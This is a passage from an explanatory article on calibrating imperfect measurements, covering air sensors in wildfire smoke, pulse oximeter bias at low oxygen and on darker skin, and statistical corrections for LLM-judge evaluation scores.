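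A network in New York City provides a test of a calibration trained without smoke data. *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability* (Hojeily, Covert and colleagues, 2025) describes packages with the same Plantower unit installed at 38 sites. The researchers kept one package beside a regulatory monitor in Queens for 16 months and used it to calibrate the rest. They used linear regression to predict the monitor's value from the package's reading and humidity, with a machine-learning adjustment below 40 µg/m³. Smoke from wildfires in Quebec covered the city in June 2023, but the researchers excluded that period from the training data so that the model would represent typical conditions. The highest remaining concentration was 45.6 µg/m³.

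They then applied the model to 18 packages that had been beside the Queens monitor during the smoke. The mean absolute error was 7.4 µg/m³, more than five times the 1.3 in ordinary air. As a share of the average concentration, the error rose only from 14 to 24 percent. Nearly all of the error was systematic, as the packages underestimated PM2.5 by 22 percent on average. R² improved from 0.90 to 0.99 because hourly concentrations covered a wider range, reaching more than 350 µg/m³.

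Hojeily and colleagues attribute the larger error to the different composition of wildfire smoke. Regressing the reference on the proxy probably contributed too, because with an R² of 0.90 the estimates should fall short by about a tenth of the distance from the mean. The average concentration was 31.2 µg/m³ in the smoke period and 9.4 in ordinary air, so this shortfall would account for about 2.2 of the 6.7 µg/m³ by which the packages read low. The rest could come from the composition of the smoke or from extending the line far beyond 45.6 µg/m³, and the published averages aren't enough to separate the two. Including the smoke period would have added paired readings at high concentrations, but the researchers were concerned that such unusual particles would bias the calibration for the rest of the year.

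## Pulse oximeters at low blood oxygen

A pulse oximeter is a small device, usually clipped to a fingertip, that uses light to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Healthy people are usually at 95 percent or above, and low values are dangerous. An oximeter that reads too high at low saturation makes someone in danger appear safe, as does an air sensor that reads too low in heavy smoke.

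The reference measurement comes from arterial blood analysed in a CO-oximeter, a laboratory instrument that measures the different forms of haemoglobin separately. It measures the blood directly, with no skin or bone in the light path. However, drawing the blood is invasive, and each sample gives only one value, while a pulse oximeter measures continuously.

Saturation can change between the oximeter reading and the blood sample, which is one source of error in comparing them. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, a study of hospital records, the median gap between the two was 4 minutes and the longest was 9.

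### From light to a saturation reading

An oximeter shines red light, at a wavelength of about 660 nanometres, and infrared light, at 900 to 940, through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more of the red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, while in the infrared the two are closer together. Skin, bone and venous blood also absorb light, but by a nearly constant amount. Arterial blood pulses with each heartbeat, so the device divides the pulsing part of each signal by the steady part and compares the two colours:

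R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

R rises as saturation falls. *Critical analysis of the relationship between arterial saturation and the ratio-of-ratios* (Blaney, Sassaroli and Fantini, 2024) derives this relation from optics, but the relation depends partly on the paths light takes through the tissue, which the maker cannot know for each finger. Makers therefore fit a calibration curve to measurements. *Noninvasive hemoglobin sensing and imaging* gives the simplest form of this curve, saturation = a + b × R. If the fitted line were 110 − 25 × R, an R of 0.6 would give a reading of 95 percent, and an R of 1.6 would give 70 percent.

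The paired sample comes from healthy volunteers who breathe air with less and less oxygen. In the protocol in *Performance of the new SmartCardia wireless, wearable oximeter*, a computer adjusts the gas to hold each volunteer's blood oxygen at a series of levels, such as 93, 90, 87 and so on down to 70 percent, for 30 to 60 seconds each. The researchers draw arterial blood at the end of each level. *Reflective oxygen saturation monitoring at hypothenar and its validation*, which describes a glove-mounted oximeter, used ten volunteers to fit the curve and ten others to check it.

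Regressing saturation on R means regressing the reference on the proxy, which pulls readings toward the middle of the volunteers' range. The effect is small in a good device. For example, if saturations are spread evenly from 70 to 100 and the noise in R is equivalent to 2 points of saturation, the fit reads about 0.8 points too high at a true saturation of 70.

Some developers calibrate against another oximeter instead of blood samples. In *The Effect of Optical Crosstalk on Accuracy of Reflectance-Type Pulse Oximeter*, researchers fitted a quadratic curve to the readings of a commercial oximeter on ten volunteers, three of them with dark skin. A new device calibrated this way can inherit any error in the older one, and comparing the two will not reveal it.

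Researchers generally stop collecting calibration data at about 70 percent saturation because deeper oxygen deprivation is too risky. A reading of 60 therefore comes from extending the calibration curve past its last data point. It still indicates an emergency, but it is weak evidence of whether the patient is at 60 or 50, or of how much a treatment has helped. Bench equipment doesn't solve this problem. In its draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews oximeters before sale, says that simulators may not represent all the relevant physiology and optics and are unsuitable for testing the accuracy of saturation readings.

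### How an accurate average can hide errors at the low end

Regulators judge accuracy by A_rms, the root mean square error of the readings against the blood values over the whole tested range. The FDA's draft recommends an A_rms below 3 percentage points for saturations from 70 to 100 percent.

Suppose a device has random scatter with a standard deviation of 1.5 points at every level, and a third of the pairs fall in each of three bands:

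| True saturation | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 0 | 2.25 |
| 80–90% | +1 | 3.25 |
| 70–80% | +4 | 18.25 |

The mean of the last column is 7.92, and its square root is 2.8, so the device meets the criterion although it reads 4 points too high in the lowest band. With fewer low values, a device can meet the criterion with an even larger error in that band. If half the pairs were in the top band, 40 percent in the middle and 10 percent at the bottom, the lowest readings could be almost 8 points too high before the square root reached 3.

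The figure can also hide an error that affects one group of people. The 2017 international standard for oximeters required at least ten volunteers, including at least two who were "darkly pigmented". If ten volunteers each contributed the same number of pairs and the random scatter was 2 points, a device could read almost 5 points too high on the two darkly pigmented volunteers at every oxygen level and still pass.

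### Undetected low oxygen in Black and white patients

Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with paired blood samples from patients receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020 and from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They counted how often the blood value was below 88 percent when the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent, which they called occult hypoxaemia. In the Michigan group, this happened in 11.7 percent of pairs from Black patients and 3.6 percent of pairs from white patients. In the intensive care group, the rates were 17.0 and 6.2 percent. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, gives an example of how such errors could cause harm. A hospital may discharge a Black patient whose oximeter reads 92 percent when the true value is low enough to require admission.

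These rates measure how often a patient's oxygen is low despite an acceptable reading, which is what a doctor looking at the display needs to know. But they depend on how common low oxygen was among the patients. If it is more common in one group, a larger share of that group's acceptable readings will be wrong even if the device is equally accurate for both groups. The records also combined devices from several manufacturers, as *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* points out, so they don't show whether some models are better than others.

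Later studies of hospital records mostly found a gap in the same direction, though often a smaller one. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study by Henry and colleagues of 26,603 intensive care patients, in which occult hypoxaemia affected 3.6 percent of white patients and 6.2 percent of Black patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports rates of 5.8 and 9.6 percent across 9,023 pairs of readings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which used records from US veterans' hospitals, found both a larger average error and more scatter in Black patients. For these patients, close agreement between one pair of readings was therefore weaker evidence that a later normal reading was right.

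*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* analysed 4,030 pairs from 579 patients and reached a different conclusion. The researchers graded skin colour on a scale instead of relying only on self-reported race, and found no clinically significant association between grade and error. The average error varied by about 0.9 points between grades (they calculated error as blood value minus reading, the reverse of the sign used here). Skin colour also varied widely within each racial category, so race is a noisy proxy for pigmentation. Using race could make the effect of pigment look smaller than it is, and could also bring in other differences between groups, such as how ill the patients were.

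Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, avoided several of these problems. They tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given COVID patients to use at home. Between June 2022 and August 2024, staff at 24 intensive care units placed the oximeters on 903 patients and drew arterial blood immediately after each reading, which gave 11,018 paired measurements. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records light reflected from the skin, and deliberately included many patients with darker skin.

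On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the model. Even a difference this small matters, because many patients were close to the thresholds for action. People in the home scheme were told to seek medical help at a reading of 94 percent or below. When blood samples measured 92 percent or below, the oximeters read above 94 in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of cases for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 percent for dark skin, depending on the model. Within each model, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin.

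A calculation shows how a small shift can have such a large effect. An unbiased oximeter whose readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points will show more than 94 for a patient at 92 about 16 percent of the time. If it reads 1.5 points too high, the share rises to 40 percent. The same shift reduces false alarms, and Martin and colleagues found fewer of them in patients with darker skin.

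How much harm these errors cause is less certain. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concluded that occult hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients. But it found that studies of the consequences were too few and too different from one another to support firm conclusions about disparities in harm.

### Low saturation, skin pigmentation and the two together

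Pulse oximeters can have larger errors at low saturation in everyone, and larger errors on dark skin at every saturation. Even together, these two patterns would not show that the difference in error between skin tones widens as saturation falls.

There is good evidence that error grows at low saturation. All five of Martin's oximeters read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. Some of this pattern may come from errors in the reference blood measurements, because the researchers modelled the oximeter reading as a function of the blood value, and noise in the blood values would flatten that relation. Because half the blood values lay between 94 and 97 percent, a random error of 1 point in the blood measurement could by itself make an accurate oximeter appear to read roughly 1.6 points too high at 88 percent. Volunteer studies cover a much wider range of saturations, which makes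 them less vulnerable to this problem, and they have also found overestimation at low saturation.

In most studies, pulse oximeter readings are higher on darker skin. Martin's direct measurements of skin tone make it less likely that this result is an artefact of racial categories. Pigment may not explain the whole gap between groups of patients. In 2022, an FDA advisory panel concluded that other factors, including poor blood flow to the finger, account for some of it.

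There is also a physical reason to expect the two effects to interact. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) traces the error to the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in ordinary oximeters. A red LED emits a band of wavelengths up to about 100 nanometres wide. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, so the light that gets through has a longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs this light less, which lowers R and raises the reading. Oxygenated haemoglobin absorbs little light anywhere in the band, so fully saturated blood gives almost no error.

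As a rough illustration, suppose the shift causes the device to miss one twentieth of the haemoglobin without oxygen. At a true saturation of 95 percent, 5 percent of the haemoglobin is without oxygen, so the device reads 0.25 percentage points too high. The error grows to 1.5 points at a saturation of 70 percent, where 30 percent is without oxygen.

Pologe and colleagues tested the idea with human blood pumped through an artificial finger. They passed the light through a glass slide coated with nail polish, which filters red light similarly to melanin. The LED oximeter overestimated saturation by more as saturation fell. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* summarizes volunteer studies by Bickler and colleagues, which found that oximeters overestimated saturation in dark-skinned volunteers and that the bias was greatest below 80 percent.

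Hospital data provide a weaker test of the interaction because doctors treat low oxygen as soon as they find it. Only 95 of the 5,656 blood samples in Martin's study had oxygen saturations below 88 percent. The volunteer studies include much lower saturations, but the volunteers don't have the poor circulation and other problems of intensive care patients.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In its January 2025 draft, the FDA recommends testing each new oximeter on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least 3,000 pairs and at least 30 percent in each of the bands 70–80, 80–90 and 90–100 percent. At least a quarter of the volunteers should come from each of three groups on the Monk Skin Tone scale, a ten-step colour chart. No volunteer should have taken part in fitting the device's calibration curve. Testers should also measure skin colour with an instrument, on the forehead and where the sensor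 touches the skin.

The overall error should be below 3 points. The average error should differ between any two skin-tone groups by less than 3.5 points at saturations from 70 to 85 percent, and by less than 1.5 points above 85 percent. A similar limit applies when testers treat instrument-measured skin colour as a continuous scale. Makers would have to show with statistical confidence that a device meets all these limits.

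Requiring a share of low readings makes it harder for a device with large errors at low oxygen levels to pass on its overall figure, and the group limits address differences between groups that the old figure could hide. But the group limits restrict only those differences, so the device in the table above could meet them if it read 4 points too high at low oxygen levels for everyone. The 1.5-point limit is also about as large as the biggest average gap in Martin's study, where even smaller gaps came with at least twice as many missed cases.

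Manufacturers have objected that the draft is too demanding. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the trade groups AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association consider the draft inconsistent with the international standards it cites. AdvaMed also argues that the FDA has not justified the extra clinical testing.

The guidance is still a draft. The FDA's plan for fiscal 2026, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, included pulse oximeters only on a list of documents under construction. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing the guidance is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the agency intends to publish it if resources permit. Even the final version would be a recommendation, not a legal requirement.

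### What recalibration can fix

A new curve can remove an error that is the same for everyone at a given R. If a device reads 4 points too high between 70 and 80 percent in all volunteers, the maker can lower that part of the curve, but the variation between people remains. *Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation Measured by Pulse Oximetry in Hypoxemia. Part 1* compares an ordinary oximeter with one that used two infrared wavelengths instead of red and infrared. After both were recalibrated, the errors of the two-infrared device still varied less than those of the ordinary one. The researchers attribute the overestimation to differences in the paths that the two wavelengths take through the tissue.

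No single curve can remove a gap between skin tones, because two people with the same R may have different saturations. If a device reads 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin, a curve centred between the groups will read 0.75 points too high on dark skin and 0.75 too low on light skin. Adding more dark-skinned volunteers to the fitting sample moves the curve toward their values but doesn't close the gap. A wider sample would let a maker fit a correction for skin tone, but the device would then have to measure pigment at the sensor. Entering the patient's race would be a poor substitute because skin colour varies so much within each category.

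Another approach is to change the light source. A red laser emits a band less than 1 nanometre wide, too narrow for melanin to shift noticeably. Pologe and colleagues compared laser oximeters with two LED models on nine volunteers with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. The typical scatter of the errors was 1.9 points for the lasers and 2.3 points for each LED model (variances of 3.54 and about 5.5). The study was small, and researchers at Zynex, which developed the laser device, worked on it. The review *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* includes a simulation by Bierman and colleagues that also linked the strength of the bias to how wide a band the light source emits. Medtronic has instead obtained FDA clearance for new signal processing, which the company says is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

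A larger volunteer study would not help check the calibration curve below 70 percent oxygen saturation, because researchers would still have to stop at that level. The main way to check it there is with blood samples from very ill patients, but these are too rare to test each oximeter model on each skin tone.

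## LLM judges that mark answers right or wrong

Many measurements of AI systems start from a verdict that an answer is right or wrong, whereas air sensors and oximeters give readings on a continuous scale. The verdicts are used to measure the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. A program can compare short answers with a key, but open-ended answers have no key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish the practice of prompting a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to grade answers in place of people. Such an LLM judge may mark a single answer or pick the better of two.

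The judge's verdict is the proxy measurement, and a human verdict on the same answer is the reference. To check a judge, developers have people mark a sample of answers right or wrong, run the judge on the same answers, and calculate two rates. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose people mark 120 of 200 answers right and 80 wrong. If the judge accepts 108 of the 120 and rejects 64 of the 80, its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8.

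Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, combines the two rates. It is 0.7 for this judge, 1 for a perfect one, and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The rate of agreement with human verdicts is a poorer measure of a judge. If 95 percent of a model's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything will agree with the human verdicts 95 percent of the time, although its J is 0.

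Human graders also make mistakes and disagree with each other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that graders have settled any disagreement by a fixed rule, and treats the result as the truth. Most of the methods below do the same.

### How a judge's errors compress the scale

An answer can earn a pass from the judge in two ways. It may be right and the judge accepts it, which happens for a share of answers equal to accuracy × sensitivity. Or it may be wrong and the judge accepts it anyway, which happens for (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity). The expected judged score is the sum:

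judged score = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, three models would score as follows:

| True accuracy | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 19% | 23.5% |
| 67% | 60% | 6.7% | 67% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 1% | 86.5% |

The judge accepts a fifth of wrong answers and rejects a tenth of right ones, so it raises the score of the weak model, whose answers are nearly all wrong, and lowers the score of the strong model, whose answers are nearly all right. These errors cancel only when a model's true accuracy equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is two thirds here. Grading more questions does not correct the strong model's score, because it only brings the score closer to 86.5 percent.

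The same formula can be written as judged score = (1 − specificity) + J × accuracy. The judged score rises in a straight line from 20 percent for a model that is always wrong to 90 percent for one that is always right, so a 10-point gap in accuracy between two models becomes a 7-point gap in judged score. Because the line stays straight even at high accuracy, unlike the response of a saturating sensor, a developer who knows the judge's error rates can convert judged scores back to accuracy exactly.

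### Two ways to correct the score

Solving the line for accuracy gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

accuracy = (judged score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the strong model, this gives (0.865 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.95. The correction inverts a regression of the judge's verdicts (the proxy) on the human verdicts (the reference). With verdicts coded as 0 or 1, the regression has slope J and intercept 1 − specificity. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the judged score by about 1.4 when J is 0.7 and by 10 when J is 0.1.

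Lee and colleagues apply the correction to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it rests on this variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + a² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the judged score, a is the corrected accuracy, n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-labelled sample. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. Human labels are most useful on right answers when the model is very accurate, because uncertainty about sensitivity then matters most, and on wrong answers when the model is very weak, because uncertainty about specificity does. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first and then choosing the mix of right and wrong answers to label.

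The other approach is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed for scientific data that machine-learning predictions supplement. It needs no assumption about how the judge errs. For an average, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the formula as:

estimate = average verdict on unlabelled answers + average of (human label − verdict) on labelled answers

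The second term estimates the judge's bias. This estimate is valid only if the labelled and unlabelled answers are random draws from the same population and nobody used the labelled answers to build the judge.

Suppose a developer has 2,200 answers from one model. The judge grades all of them, and people label a random 200. In the labelled sample, people accept 188 answers (94 percent). The judge accepts 172 (86 percent), including 169 of the 188 right answers and 3 of the 12 wrong ones. Among the other 2,000 answers, the judge accepts 86.5 percent. Prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of 86.5 + (94 − 86) = 94.5 percent. Rogan–Gladen uses the judge's sensitivity (169/188 = 0.899) and specificity (9/12 = 0.75) in the sample, and gives (0.865 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.899 + 0.75 − 1), or 94.8 percent.

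When the judge is poor, prediction-powered inference can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with an adjustable weight. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the estimate in a form that covers all these methods:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average elsewhere − judge's average in the sample)

A weight λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. Rogan–Gladen corresponds to a weight of 1/J when its error rates come from the same sample. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. With many more judged answers than labelled ones, that λ is close to the slope of the reference-on-proxy fit, so choosing between PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen again means choosing which variable to predict. As J falls toward zero, the PPI++ weight does too, and the estimate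 comes to depend only on the human labels, while the Rogan–Gladen weight grows without limit. In the example, PPI++ uses a λ of about 0.28 and gives 94.1 percent.

The estimates are similar, but their precision differs. The table gives approximate 95 percent margins of error, in percentage points, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, using 200 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled answers.

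| | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | ±3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.7 | ±6.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 | ±4.6 |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 | ±2.7 |

The judge adds almost no information about the stronger model's accuracy. When 95 percent of answers are right, about 70 percent of the answers this judge rejects are also right, so a rejection is weak evidence of an error. A developer who already has 200 random labels for such a model would get a better accuracy estimate by averaging them than by using them for a Rogan–Gladen correction.

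Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labelled answers are not a sample of the answers being scored. Suppose the paired sample contains 100 right and 100 wrong answers collected from several models. The judge accepts 110 of the 200, or 55 percent, while people accept 50 percent. Prediction-powered inference would then wrongly lower the strong model's score from 86.5 percent to 81.5 percent. Rogan–Gladen would still give 95 percent, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how many of the labelled answers are right. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. The advantage holds only if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, and not on other factors such as which model wrote it.

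### Reusing one calibration for two models

Fiedler tested that condition on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models from Google and Alibaba, answered the questions, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B served as judges. A judge received the question and the model's reasoning, without the final answer letter, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels.

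Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. For the shared Rogan–Gladen correction, Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers only and applied those rates to both models. A developer who has labels for a current model but no budget to label a new model's answers might do the same.

In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

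| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | −0.242 |
| Specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 | −0.047 |
| Youden's J | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw judged score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |
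| PPI++, separate calibrations | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

(The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the last column can differ slightly from the gap between the other two.)

Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from −49 to −19. When two models share a calibration, the specificity terms cancel, so the corrected difference is the difference in judged scores divided by J. Here that is −12.7 / 0.382, or about −33. Because J is positive, dividing by it cannot change the sign of the difference. The judge's scores had already ranked the models in the wrong order, and the correction made the apparent gap 2.6 times as large.

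Fiedler derives the bias in the estimate for the model that borrows the other's calibration:

bias = [accuracy × difference in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy) × difference in specificity] / J

Each difference is the borrowing model's rate minus the rate of the model that supplied the labels, and J is calculated for the model that supplied the labels. For Gemma 3, the formula gives (0.766 × −0.242 − 0.234 × −0.047) / 0.382, or about −46 points. This explains most of the fall from 76.6 to 24.4 percent, and the rest comes from sampling error. Because the formula divides by J, the same mismatch causes a larger error when the judge is weak.

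Separate calibrations removed the false confidence but did not solve the problem. The Rogan–Gladen interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate was three times the true difference, which fell outside the interval of 6 to 24 points. Doubling the number of labels for PPI++ left the estimate almost unchanged at +14.2. More sophisticated statistics can't make up for a judge with a J of 0.09.

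The second judge was better, with a J of 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen, but the shared correction still gave −21.8 points. Both judges accepted 74.6 percent of Gemma 3's right answers, so the cause is probably in those answers rather than in one judge. The answer key may also contribute, because it gives credit for a correct letter even if the reasoning is bad, while the judges had instructions to grade the reasoning. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be justified rejections of lucky answers, which makes the J values uncertain as measures of judge quality. But if models differ in how often they reach the correct letter through bad reasoning, that difference would distort a shared calibration as much as real judging mistakes would.

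In mathematics, the danger was harder to see in advance because the 95 percent interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J between Gemma 3 (0.40) and Qwen (0.52) included zero. The two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but with the shared correction, Gemma 3 appeared to trail Qwen by 8.9 points (interval for the difference, −15.6 to −3.0). With PPI++, the estimated gap was 0.9 points in the same direction.

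The law questions show the compression of low scores in real data. The two models' true accuracies were 33 and 31 percent, but Mistral Large scored them at 72 and 70. Because it overstated both by almost the same amount, the raw gap of 2.5 points was very close to the true gap of 2.6. A developer who looked only at the gap would have wrongly concluded that the judge was very accurate.

Fiedler also simulated a true gap of 5 points between two models, with a judge whose J was 0.3 for one of them. When its J for the other was 0.6, the shared correction gave estimates further from the true gap than the raw scores did, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

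The paper recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J with its interval. An interval that excludes zero rules out sharing a calibration between the models, but sharing may still be unsafe when the interval includes zero, as the mathematics case shows. The check also needs human labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labeling. The study covers only four subjects and two models, too few to show how often calibrations fail to transfer when the judge is strong.

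### Testing the corrected scores of each system

A developer can also test the corrected scores directly. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Landesberg and Narayan did this with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Five systems answered every prompt:

- Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which supplied the answers for fitting the calibration curve
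- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with different standing instructions
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a system set up to give confusing, unhelpful answers

The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the reference was OpenAI's GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. Both gave graded scores, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. They fitted the calibration curve by isotonic regression. In one version they first accounted for answer length, because LLM judges often give long answers higher scores regardless of quality.

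They then took a sample of reference scores for each of the other four systems and tested whether the mean residual was zero. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per system for this test. Three systems passed, but the unhelpful one failed because its corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average (reported as −0.31, since the paper subtracts in the opposite order). The error did not change the ranking, with this system still last, but it made the system's score useless as a measure of quality. In such cases they advise fitting a new curve or reporting no score.

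Part of the failure may come from extrapolation. An ordinary system seldom gives deliberately bad answers, so the curve was fitted to few low scores, and isotonic regression stays flat beyond its last step. The judge may also score confusing answers too highly. The mean residual cannot separate these causes.

The study also found that when the researchers computed 95 percent confidence intervals from the raw judge scores, none of the intervals from 50 repeated runs contained the reference average. Thousands of scores make such an interval very narrow, but it is centred on the wrong value. Calibrating the scores while treating the calibration curve as exact raised coverage to only 15 to 52 percent, because the curve was fitted to few labels. Coverage reached about 95 percent when the researchers refitted the curve on resampled data and added the average residual of the labelled answers, the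 same kind of term that prediction-powered inference uses. These figures exclude the unhelpful system.

Calibration mattered less for ranking. The raw judge ordered 91 percent of system pairs correctly, compared with 94 percent after calibration with the length adjustment.

Because the reference was a language model, 95 percent coverage means that the intervals usually contained GPT-5's average score. They may not contain the average human score as often. The judge and GPT-5 also came from the same company and may share preferences, such as for a certain style. Comparing their scores cannot reveal an error they share. A smaller experiment on programming tasks had a more independent reference, because tests determined whether the code worked. After calibration, GPT-4o mini scored its own programs 0.065 too high on average.

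A mean residual of zero can hide large errors at the extremes, as an oximeter's overall error figure can. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this and suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range.

They also compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, where the judge had to predict which answer people preferred. J averaged 0.41. Both methods' intervals had about the right coverage, but the 95 percent margins were ±1.5 points for the calibration curve and ±13.6 for Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen's margins were wider because it reduces the judge's confidence to a yes or no, while the curve uses the confidence itself, and because it divides by J, which was small here.

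The result changed when the paired sample had a different mix of preferences from the test data. People preferred the first answer in about 51 percent of test pairs. When that share was 30 or 70 percent in the paired sample, the calibration curve was off by 14 points, toward the sample's share, while the bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 1 point. Any fit that predicts the reference from the proxy has this limitation, because it depends on the population sampled. The curve is much more precise if the paired sample resembles the cases in use. If it does not, Rogan–Gladen is safer, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

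### How many human labels a judge can save

If every new model needs its own human labels, a judge is useful to the extent that it reduces the number needed. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, both coded as 0 or 1. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best general correction gives an estimate with 1 − ρ² times the variance of one based on the human labels alone, so it needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels for the same precision. For example, a judge with a ρ² of 0.2 reduces the number of human labels needed by 20 percent.

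*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, correcting its verdicts against trusted labels can't reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. For right-or-wrong verdicts, counting mistakes shows why. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly, the judge makes 10 mistakes, as many as the model.

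The mistakes do the least harm if they are all false rejections. The judge then rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken and ρ² is 0.44. If the mistakes are all false acceptances, the judge accepts every answer, and its verdicts give the developer no information. For a model with accuracy a, the largest possible ρ² is (2a − 1) / (2a), which stays below one half but approaches it as a approaches 1.

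This argument holds only if the judge does better than chance, because reversing the verdicts of a judge that was always wrong would make them all correct. Accuracy here means the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. The correction must also estimate the judge's error rates from the same human labels. A judge that is more accurate than the model can save many more labels. With a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95, it would save about 85 percent of them for the same model. The limit therefore matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theorem allows.

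Landesberg and Narayan's claim of a 14-fold reduction in cost does not contradict this. They compared their method with having GPT-5 score every answer from all five systems, while the theorem compares using a judge and some labels with using more labels and no judge. Their figure also depends on the assumption that the first system's calibration applies to the other four. Adding labels to test that assumption would reduce the saving.

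### Limits on error rates and corrections for groups

One way to get past the limit is to know the judge's error rates from an outside source. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the variance when those rates are known exactly. It is 1 / (1 + r × ρ²) of the variance from human labels alone, where r is the number of judge-only answers per human-labelled one. With a ρ² of 0.2 and an r of 10, this is a third, compared with 82 percent when the rates have to be estimated from the labels. Knowing the rates therefore reduces the variance far more than the judge's verdicts do by themselves, which is why it is appealing to carry the rates over from another model.

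But if the assumed rates are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data will not remove. The researchers measured failure rates, such as the share of a model's outputs that are unsafe, and found that errors in the assumed false alarm rate matter most when failures are rare. If 1 percent of outputs are unsafe, nearly all the outputs the judge sees are safe, so even a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can be as large as the unsafe rate being estimated.

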